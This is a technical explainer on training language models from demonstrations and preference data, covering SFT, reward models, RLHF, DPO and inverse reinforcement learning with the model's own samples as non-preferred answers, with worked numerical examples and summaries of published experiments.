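# Learning from Demonstrations and Preferences Together in Language Model Alignment: The Role of the Model's Own Non-Preferred Samples

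## Demonstrations, preferences and the standard training pipeline

Learning from demonstrations and preferences together is an approach to aligning large language models, which means adjusting them so that their answers match what people want. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and writes by sampling one token at a time. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions well.

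Alignment training instills that tendency using two kinds of human data. A demonstration is a prompt with one answer, which an expert wrote or chose, for the model to imitate. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which somebody marked as better. Models usually learn from demonstrations first and preferences afterwards, with different mathematics for each. Newer methods fit both at once, or apply techniques built for preferences to demonstrations. Nearly all of these methods rely on answers that the model itself generates.

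### One prompt, three answers

In their mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) illustrate demonstration and preference data with a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely and give a reason, and includes a short draft that apologises and names a new deadline. The preference pair contains this answer and "Just say you were busy and didn't have time", with the polite answer labelled as preferred. A third answer could come from the model in training instead of a person. Given the same prompt, the model might produce a courteous email that apologises at length but never mentions when the work will arrive.

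From the demonstration, a learner can infer that an expert endorsed this answer, but not which features earned the endorsement (the apology, the deadline, the tone) or how much worse another answer would have been. The preference pair is more specific, because its two answers differ mainly in courtesy and the label favours the courteous one. But the label is only relative, since a labeller who sees two bad answers still has to pick one. No human has judged the sampled answer. It shows what the model writes now, and comparing it with the demonstration reveals a fault (the missing deadline) that the rude answer would not have revealed. The sampled answer might also have been as good as the demonstration, in which case treating it as worse would be a mistake.

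### Supervised fine-tuning

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives $y$ in reply to $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Seen this way, as a distribution over answers, the model is a policy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the demonstrated answers by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

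where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the demonstration dataset. It is the next-token objective of pretraining, restricted to expert answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, point out that this loss has the same solution as minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^E \| \pi_\theta)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the expert's distribution $\pi^E$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first, and it is zero only when the two agree. SFT is therefore fairly literal imitation. Only the demonstrated answer to each prompt appears in the loss. Since probabilities sum to one, raising that answer's probability lowers the total probability of the others, but no term in the loss distinguishes nearly right answers from very bad ones. Li and colleagues give a toy example with three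 equally likely answers and a single demonstration of the third. The SFT optimum puts probability 1 on the third answer and 0 on the other two, regardless of their quality.

### Reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds two stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and ran SFT on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt for about 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Most of these outputs came from the SFT model. The rejected answers in the standard pipeline are therefore already very often the model's own samples, rejected because a human ranked them lower.

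To turn such labels into a score, one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The same formula follows if the labeller sees each reward through independent Gumbel-distributed noise and picks whichever looks larger. Some allowance for noise is certainly needed, since Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60% of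 the time, where guessing would give 25%.

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been swapped for one that produces a single number. Fitting it means maximising the probability of the labels, or equivalently minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. The demonstrations affected the reward only through this shift and through the SFT weights used to initialize the reward model.

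In the last stage the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score while a penalty restrains the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from it. The penalty matters because the reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other labellers. Optimising hard against such a score will produce answers that score well but read badly. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the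 reward model is valid and preserves variety. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which was needed because they had asked people to judge only style.

Sampling discrete tokens breaks the chain of derivatives, so one cannot differentiate this objective directly. Most early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The extra stages improved InstructGPT's outputs in the judgement of labellers, who ranked the PPO models above models with SFT alone. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

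### The optimal policy and the implicit reward

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and much of the later work depends on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. For one prompt, write out the KL term and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

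The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$ and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

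Suppose that for the student's email, the reference model gives the polite answer probability 0.2, the rude one 0.3 and the one without a deadline 0.5, and that their rewards are 2, 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are about 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are about 0.73, 0.02 and 0.25. A lower penalty gives the reward more influence, but an answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

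One can also read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

The second term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two probabilities, is the implicit reward, a score that one can read off a policy without any separate reward model. In the example with $\beta = 1$ it comes to about 0.86, −1.14 and −0.14, which are the original rewards less a constant 1.14. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it sums over every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley–Terry needs only their difference, so it cancels. Write $s_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of the model in training, which is the same term with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. The loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is then

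$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of $r$. Training needs no reward model and no sampling. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint remains only through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss that raised and lowered the same probabilities without the weighting, the model responded to summarisation prompts by repeating the word "when".

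They found that DPO matched or beat PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues are less convinced that the two are interchangeable. DPO's derivation assumes a policy that is optimal for some reward, but DPO drops that requirement when it trains $\pi_\theta$ directly. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small counterexample in which the reference model splits its probability between two answers and gives a third none. After training on one pair made of the first two, a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to the third answer, which is absent from the data. The KL penalty in RLHF rules out such a policy. They also reproduce a comparison on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data, in which GPT-4 as judge favoured the PPO model 42 times and the DPO model 30 times, with 28 ties. This modest advantage for PPO is consistent with the counterexample.

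### What "base model" means

In this literature, a "base model" has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although the term ordinarily means a model fresh from pretraining. Rafailov and colleagues call the SFT model the "base reference policy". *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) starts from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of demonstration dialogues. Within a few pages, Zeng and colleagues use the term for both Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is only pretrained, and mistral-7b-sft-beta, which is the same network after SFT on UltraChat.

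The safer term is *starting model*, meaning the model a given run begins from. If that model has already been through SFT on UltraChat and the new method uses UltraChat again, an improvement "over the base model" measures how much the method gains from demonstrations that SFT has already used, not how much demonstrations would help an untuned model.

### Both kinds of data as human choices

SFT and reward modelling look like unrelated procedures, but one can derive both kinds of data from a single picture of human behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed it for robots. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from some set of options $\mathcal{C}$, made by a person who tends towards options with higher reward:

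$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp(\kappa\, r(c'))}.$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If $\mathcal{C}$ holds two answers and $\kappa = 1$, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labellers four texts at a time and fitted the reward with the four-option version of the formula. If $\mathcal{C}$ holds every answer the expert could have written, the formula describes a demonstration.

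For language models, Zeng and colleagues treat the expert's answer as a draw from $\pi^*$, the optimal policy derived above, so the denominator is $Z(x)$ and each possible answer is weighted by its reference probability. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) extends this to pairs using the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing some options leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. With only two answers to choose from, the probability of choosing $y_w$ is $\pi^*(y_w|x) / (\pi^*(y_w|x) + \pi^*(y_l|x))$. This reduces to Bradley–Terry, up to the scale of the reward, when the reference model treats all answers as equally likely. No real reference model does, so the unification is exact only in an idealised case. In practice one uses plain Bradley–Terry for the pairs, which is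 reasonable because a labeller comparing two answers has no reason to care how probable they are under the reference model.

On this view, a demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison. A perfectly reliable expert's answer has a reward at least as high as every alternative, whereas a label on a pair establishes only one inequality. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal shows that the person dislikes the route that crosses the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstrated route gives information about both, because some of the routes the person could have chosen instead never reach the goal.

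Demonstration data does not record the answers the expert passed over. When a labeller chooses between two answers, the rejected one goes into the dataset, but an expert writing a demonstration starts from a blank page. The alternatives appear only in the sum in the denominator, which is infeasible to compute because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses, allows more than $10^{510}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Li and colleagues point out in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* that Bradley–Terry needs pairs, which demonstrations do not provide. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that assumes the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward. Assuming that the expert chose from every possible answer carries this risk, since someone with ten minutes to write did not really consider them all.

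The standard pipeline estimates the reward almost entirely from preferences, which is odd if demonstrations are evidence about the same reward. Li and colleagues argue in their paper on joint learning that this wastes information, and that the waste does the most harm when good preference pairs are scarce. Whether they are right depends on what changes when a single reward has to account for both datasets. It also depends on where to get the rejected answers that demonstrations lack, and whether the model's own samples can serve as rejected answers when nobody has judged them to be worse.

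## Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

Fitting a reward model normally takes pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but demonstrations are enough if one assumes that the expert chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this assumption and looks for the reward under which the observed behaviour would be close to optimal. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li and colleagues adapt a maximum-likelihood version of IRL to language models. It follows from their derivation that the model's own samples serve as the rejected answers that demonstrations lack, even though no one has judged those samples.

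### Maximum-likelihood IRL

Let $r_\phi$ be a reward model with parameters $\phi$. By the solution to the RLHF objective, each such reward has one best policy,

$$\pi_\phi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\phi(x)},$$

where $Z_\phi(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers. Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability:

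$$\max_\phi\; \ell(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y|x)\big].$$

This is the SFT objective with different parameters. SFT adjusts the probabilities of answers directly, while this method adjusts the rewards that determine them.

The problem looks expensive, because every change to the reward changes the policy that is best for it. The formula for $\pi_\phi$ removes the difficulty. Its logarithm is

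$$\log\pi_\phi(y|x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x),$$

and the derivative of the normalising constant's logarithm is

$$\nabla_\phi \log Z_\phi(x) = \sum_{\tilde y}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y|x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,\tilde y)/\beta}}{Z_\phi(x)}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,\tilde y)}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big].$$

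The weights in the sum are the policy's own probabilities, so the sum is an average over the answers that the policy would generate. The whole gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\phi\,\ell(\phi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big).$$

A step along this gradient raises the reward of demonstrated answers and lowers the reward of answers that the policy generates. The subtracted average comes entirely from $Z_\phi(x)$, a sum that includes every answer the expert did not give. We cannot compute that sum, but we can estimate the average by sampling answers from the policy. These samples are the self-generated negatives, and they represent the alternatives missing from the data.

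The derivation does not require the samples to be worse than the demonstrations. If the policy already matched the expert, its samples would be just as good, the two averages would cancel, and training would stop. A good sample still loses reward at the step where it appears. If the expert also gives such answers, other demonstrations will restore that reward. But demonstration datasets often contain only one answer per prompt, in which case only similar answers to other prompts can restore it.

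### One step with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with equal probability under the reference model, and the expert demonstrated only C. Give each answer its own adjustable reward, starting at 0, and set $\beta = 1$. The policy starts with probability 1/3 on each answer. The demonstration contributes 1 to the gradient for C and the policy's average takes away 1/3, which leaves +2/3. A and B get only the subtraction, −1/3 each. After a step of size 1, C's probability is

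$$\frac{e^{2/3}}{e^{2/3} + 2e^{-1/3}} \approx 0.58,$$

and A and B have 0.21 each. At the next step the gradient for C is only 0.42, because the policy now generates C more often. C's probability goes to 0.72, then 0.80, and approaches 1 without reaching it.

With real models, one samples an answer instead of averaging over all of them. A third of the time, the first sample would be C, and the gain and loss would cancel. Otherwise, C would gain 1 and the sampled answer would lose 1. On average, C would still gain 2/3 and each other answer would still lose 1/3. The calculation doesn't depend on A's quality, so A's reward would fall by the same amount even if A were an excellent answer that the expert happened not to write.

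### The RFT algorithm

Li and colleagues show that the nested problem is equivalent to a contest between the reward and the policy:

$$\max_\phi\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}},\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Changes to the reward widen the gap between demonstrations and samples, and changes to the policy narrow it, subject to the usual KL penalty. Their algorithm, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), alternates between the two:

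1. Take prompts with their demonstrations, and sample one answer per prompt from the current policy.
2. Update the reward model $K$ times, raising the reward of the demonstrations and lowering that of the samples.
3. Run reinforcement learning against the updated reward to bring the policy close to its new optimum, then return to step 1, for $T$ rounds in all.

They prove that at some point in training the expected squared length of the objective's gradient falls to the order of $1/\sqrt{TK} + 1/T$ or below, assuming that step 3 finds the exact optimum. In their experiments, however, they set $T = 1$, training the reward model over the whole dataset and then the policy once. The $1/T$ term therefore stays at 1, and the guarantee gives no useful bound for the version they tested. All the negatives also come from the starting model, rather than from the improving policy that the gradient requires.

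Keeping the samples fixed creates another difficulty. The gap between the two rewards can then grow without limit, because no new samples arrive to push back. Zeng and colleagues, in their tutorial, recommend passing the gap through the log-sigmoid function, which flattens out once the gap is large. The reward step then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}},\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big)\big],$$

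which is the ordinary reward-model loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's sample as the non-preferred one. Anyone with an RLHF pipeline can run this by changing the data. It costs about as much as RLHF: Li and colleagues estimate the time at two SFT runs plus one round of generation.

To test RFT, they turned Anthropic-HH, a preference dataset of paired dialogue replies, into a demonstration dataset by hiding the rejected replies. They first ran SFT on Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, using about 160,000 chosen replies. They then scored the replies with Beaver, a public 7-billion-parameter reward model, and kept the best 10,000 to compare further SFT with RFT. On held-out pairs, they measured the log-probability gap, $\log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$. The RFT model gave the chosen replies higher probability than the rejected ones, while the SFT model favored the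 rejected ones, although neither model was trained on rejected replies. RFT's outputs also scored higher than SFT's under Beaver.

The log-probability gap behind this reversal is a crude measure. Each token makes a reply's total log-probability more negative, so differences in length can produce a gap with no difference in judged quality. Beaver both selected the training data and graded the outputs, so no independent judge confirmed RFT's lead over SFT. This overlap doesn't explain the lead, though, because SFT received the same selected data.

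### Why the optimum is the SFT solution

Learning a reward can't improve on SFT if the reward can be any function and the optimisation is exact, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that it does improve on SFT doesn't hold in that case. Any policy $\pi$ that gives zero probability wherever the reference model does is optimal for its own implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Requiring a policy to be optimal for some reward therefore rules out none of these policies. Maximising likelihood over rewards then finds the same policy as maximising it over policies directly, which is SFT.

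The paper's three-answer example seems to contradict this, because SFT puts all its probability on the demonstrated answer, C, while IRL leaves some on A and B. IRL does so only because the paper restricts the reward to lie between 0 and $R$, and one could put a similar cap on SFT. Under this cap, the best choice is a reward of $R$ for C and 0 for A and B, which gives C a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, this is 0.58 for $R = 1$ and 0.99 for $R = 5$, and it tends to 1 as $R$ increases. The single gradient step above also gives 0.58, because it too makes C's reward exactly 1 higher than the others, so stopping early has the same effect in this example as bounding the reward.

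SFT takes the same step if the policy computes its three probabilities by exponentiating and normalising three adjustable scores, as a language model does for its next token. The derivative of $\log\pi(C)$ with respect to the scores is +2/3 for C and −1/3 for A and B, so the normalisation already makes SFT lower the scores of A and B as it raises C's. One step of SFT also takes C's probability from 0.33 to 0.58.

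A short identity extends this to any policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y|x)\big] = \sum_{\tilde y}\pi_\theta(\tilde y|x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tilde y|x)}{\pi_\theta(\tilde y|x)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_{\tilde y}\pi_\theta(\tilde y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

If the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the separate reward model, the IRL gradient becomes the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ on demonstrations minus its average over the policy's own samples. That average is zero, so only the SFT gradient remains. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for a linear variant of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method that trains the policy directly on demonstration–sample pairs. In that setting, generating samples adds computation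 and noise but doesn't change the average gradient.

The identity holds only when the samples come from the current policy and the loss is linear in the reward gap. Practical methods often reuse older samples and apply a log-sigmoid, so they can do better or worse than SFT. The identity also does not hold for a separate reward model, because the gradient of its output is not the gradient of a log-probability. Fitting such a model requires the samples, since without them the model could lower the loss by giving every answer a higher score. But the final policy is still the SFT solution if the reward is unrestricted and the optimisation is exact.

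Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from SFT and prove that its objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, another form of IRL. An SFT model therefore already contains a reward for every token. They recover that reward by comparison with a baseline and use it for reinforcement learning. The resulting models outperform the original SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. If this result holds, a reward can be useful even when it comes entirely from an SFT run, and its usefulness can't be explained by SFT having failed to extract it.

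### Where a real gain could come from

Advocates of IRL usually argue that it reduces distribution shift. During SFT a model continues text that the expert wrote, but in use it continues its own. One odd token produces a passage unlike the training data, which makes the next error more likely. Zeng and colleagues note in the tutorial that, in theory, the regret of direct imitation on sequential tasks grows with the square of the number of steps. Training on the model's own output should help, because that is the kind of text the model will continue in use.

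Swamy and colleagues doubt that the argument applies to language models. Practising on one's own mistakes classically helps because it teaches the learner to recover from them, but a language model that only appends tokens cannot delete a wrong one. It can still correct itself later in the text, which matters more for long chains of reasoning than for short replies. Scoring whole answers instead of tokens doesn't help by itself either, since SFT already minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^E\|\pi)$ over complete answers, as Sun and van der Schaar (2024) note in *InverseRLignment*.

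Reversing the divergence matters when the policy is too small to match the expert. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^E\|\pi)$ is large if the policy gives low probability to something the expert writes. A small model trained to minimise it spreads its probability over everything in the data, including regions where it writes badly. The reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^E)$, is large if the policy writes things the expert would not, so minimising it favours a narrower model that does a few things well. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a divergence in this reversed direction, from the policy to the ideal policy for the reward. RFT's reinforcement learning step can therefore give a limited model a different policy than SFT would.

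Swamy and colleagues look to the reward model to explain why training on fresh samples scored by a reward model regularly beats training directly on the dataset that reward model learned from. This is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its dataset does, and sampling from the policy adds none.

They reproduced the gap in a tightly controlled experiment in which Pythia models summarised Reddit posts. Both arms used the same SFT checkpoint, human preference pairs and optimiser, DPO. One arm ran DPO directly on the human pairs. The other fitted a reward model to those pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policies trained on fresh samples did better. Applying the second procedure to a policy already trained with DPO improved it further,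 with no new human data.

The results counted against several familiar explanations. Both arms used the same regularisation, so a weaker pull towards the reference model in one of them could not explain the difference. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if redundant samples merely made optimisation easier. The extra round on fresh samples still helped when the researchers restricted all the training pairs to samples from the SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, so the reward model did not need a wider range of data than the policy.

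They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, you can learn to judge routes from paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but to learn a policy you have to know the right direction at every cell. If simple functions take less data to learn, a dataset too small to determine a good policy can still be enough to learn a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for a simple reward, while direct training searches among all policies. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries. Reward models with a single output score also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those built from a policy's token probabilities.

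This account is compatible with the equivalence between IRL and SFT. The equivalence assumes that reward and policy can represent the same functions and that optimisation is exact, but it does not determine which function a network will find from limited data. Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it, which seems about right. Their experiments use preference pairs. They argue that demonstrations work analogously, but a reward fitted to demonstrations has to make different distinctions from one fitted to preference pairs.

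### The authorship shortcut

The two answers in a preference pair usually come from the same model or similar ones, so the label has to reflect something about the answers other than their source. When a demonstration is paired with a model sample, the sources differ, and minimizing the loss becomes a classification task whose simplest solution may be to detect which source produced each answer.

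With unlimited data, the log-sigmoid loss reaches its minimum when the reward equals

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^E(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)},$$

up to a constant for each prompt, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the samples. This log-ratio is high for any feature that is commoner in the expert's text, whether or not it makes an answer better. Suppose that the expert who wrote the email advice closes every draft with "Kind regards" and the model never does. A reward model can then separate the two sources perfectly by looking for the closing. Reinforcement learning against it would teach the policy to add "Kind regards", and the email might still omit the new deadline.

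Alternating between reward and policy updates offers some protection against this shortcut. Once the policy adds the closing, its fresh samples contain it too, so the reward model must be fitted to another difference. With a single round and fixed samples, the shortcut stays in the reward. The result also depends on the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. If the samples come from the reference model, the best policy for the fitted reward is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi^E/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 1$ this is the expert's distribution, but for $\beta < 1$ it exaggerates the expert's differences from the reference. For example, if an expert gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reference is uniform, the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ gives them with probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This exaggeration could make the model better than the expert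 if the expert's distinctive habits are good ones, but if they are only stylistic, the model just overuses them.

Sun and van der Schaar want the overshoot without the shortcut. They call the problem heterogeneity, and they propose keeping the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data altogether. First they run SFT on the demonstrations. Then they train a reward model to prefer the SFT model's samples to those of the starting model. Both sets of samples come from versions of one network, so they differ mainly in what SFT changed. The researchers compare this pairing, Init-SFT, with three others:

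| Reward model | Preferred answers | Non-preferred answers | Authorship clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT | Samples from the SFT model | Samples from the starting model | Weak |
| Init-Demo | Demonstrations | Samples from the starting model | Strong |
| SFT-Demo | Demonstrations | Samples from the SFT model | Strongest |
| Preference-based | Answers labelled better | Answers labelled worse | None |

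They expect SFT-Demo to be the most vulnerable. SFT has already brought the model closer to the expert in quality, so authorship accounts for more of the remaining difference.

The experiments tested the pairings on the "harmless" and "helpful" portions of Anthropic's dialogue data, using demonstrations written by GPT-4. The harmless task had 25,600 demonstrations and started from GPT-2, while the helpful task had 42,700 and started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. To isolate the reward model's contribution, the experiments used best-of-$N$ selection instead of reinforcement learning. In this method, the SFT model generates $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. When independent public reward models scored the results, Init-SFT did best of the three demonstration-based pairings and matched or beat the preference-based model. On the harmless task, GPT-4's demonstrations scored 1.70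 and the SFT model scored 1.79. Selection with Init-SFT raised the score to 2.17 with best-of-10 and 2.33 with best-of-50.

Results were more mixed when GPT-4 compared the Init-SFT selections with those of the model trained on human preference labels. On the harmless task, GPT-4 preferred the Init-SFT selections 42% of the time and the preference-based model's 23% of the time. On the helpful task, the figures were 32% and 38%. Init-SFT selections beat single answers from the SFT model in 68% of harmless comparisons and 93% of helpful ones, but best-of-$N$ uses $N$ times as much computation per answer, and the preference-based model's selections also beat single SFT answers in 94% of helpful comparisons. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so its judgements may partly reflect a preference for answers that resemble its own.

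The ranking of the pairings is more informative, because every reward model selected from the SFT model's outputs. It suggests that authorship clues do harm in practice, at least with small models and a very different teacher. But Init-SFT's reward measures the direction in which SFT moved the model, so if SFT mostly taught formatting, selecting for the reward will produce more formatting. RFT was also tested on Anthropic-HH, where language models wrote both replies in each pair, so a model that had only learned to recognise its own style would have had little basis for choosing between the replies. RFT's success there is some evidence that a reward fitted to demonstrations and samples can capture more than authorship.

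### Iterating with an explicit reward model

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, first train a reward model on demonstrations paired with samples from an SFT model, the pairing that Sun and van der Schaar consider riskiest. After each round of reinforcement learning, however, they draw new samples from the improved policy and retrain the reward model. This keeps their method closer to the gradient derived above than single-round RFT. They also bound the error from having a finite number $N$ of demonstrations, and this bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the bound applies to a reward fixed in advance, so a reward model fitted to those same demonstrations can still overfit them.

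In their first experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained with RLHF wrote 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts to serve as demonstrations. The researchers ran SFT on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with these summaries, then alternated between reward learning and PPO. Over the rounds, the reward model became more accurate on human preference labels, which were not used to train it. With GPT-4o as the judge, the small model's win rate against the large one rose from 24% after SFT to 33%.

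The held-out accuracy matters most here because it shows that the reward moved closer to human judgement and not just to the teacher's style. However, two conditions were favourable. The teacher and student belong to the same model family, which should weaken clues about which model wrote a response. The teacher had also learned from human preferences, so the student received information about them through the demonstrations. The experiment shows that IRL can transmit preferences through demonstrations, but it does not show that IRL can learn them from demonstrations that people wrote unaided.

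The second experiment applied two rounds of the method to UltraChat dialogues, starting from mistral-7b-sft-beta, which had already undergone SFT on the same dialogues. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that another model grades out of 10, the policy's score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six automatic benchmarks, rose from 60.0% to 62.8%. More than half of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which measures resistance to common falsehoods; the score there rose from 43.0% to 53.3%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.7% to 58.1%.

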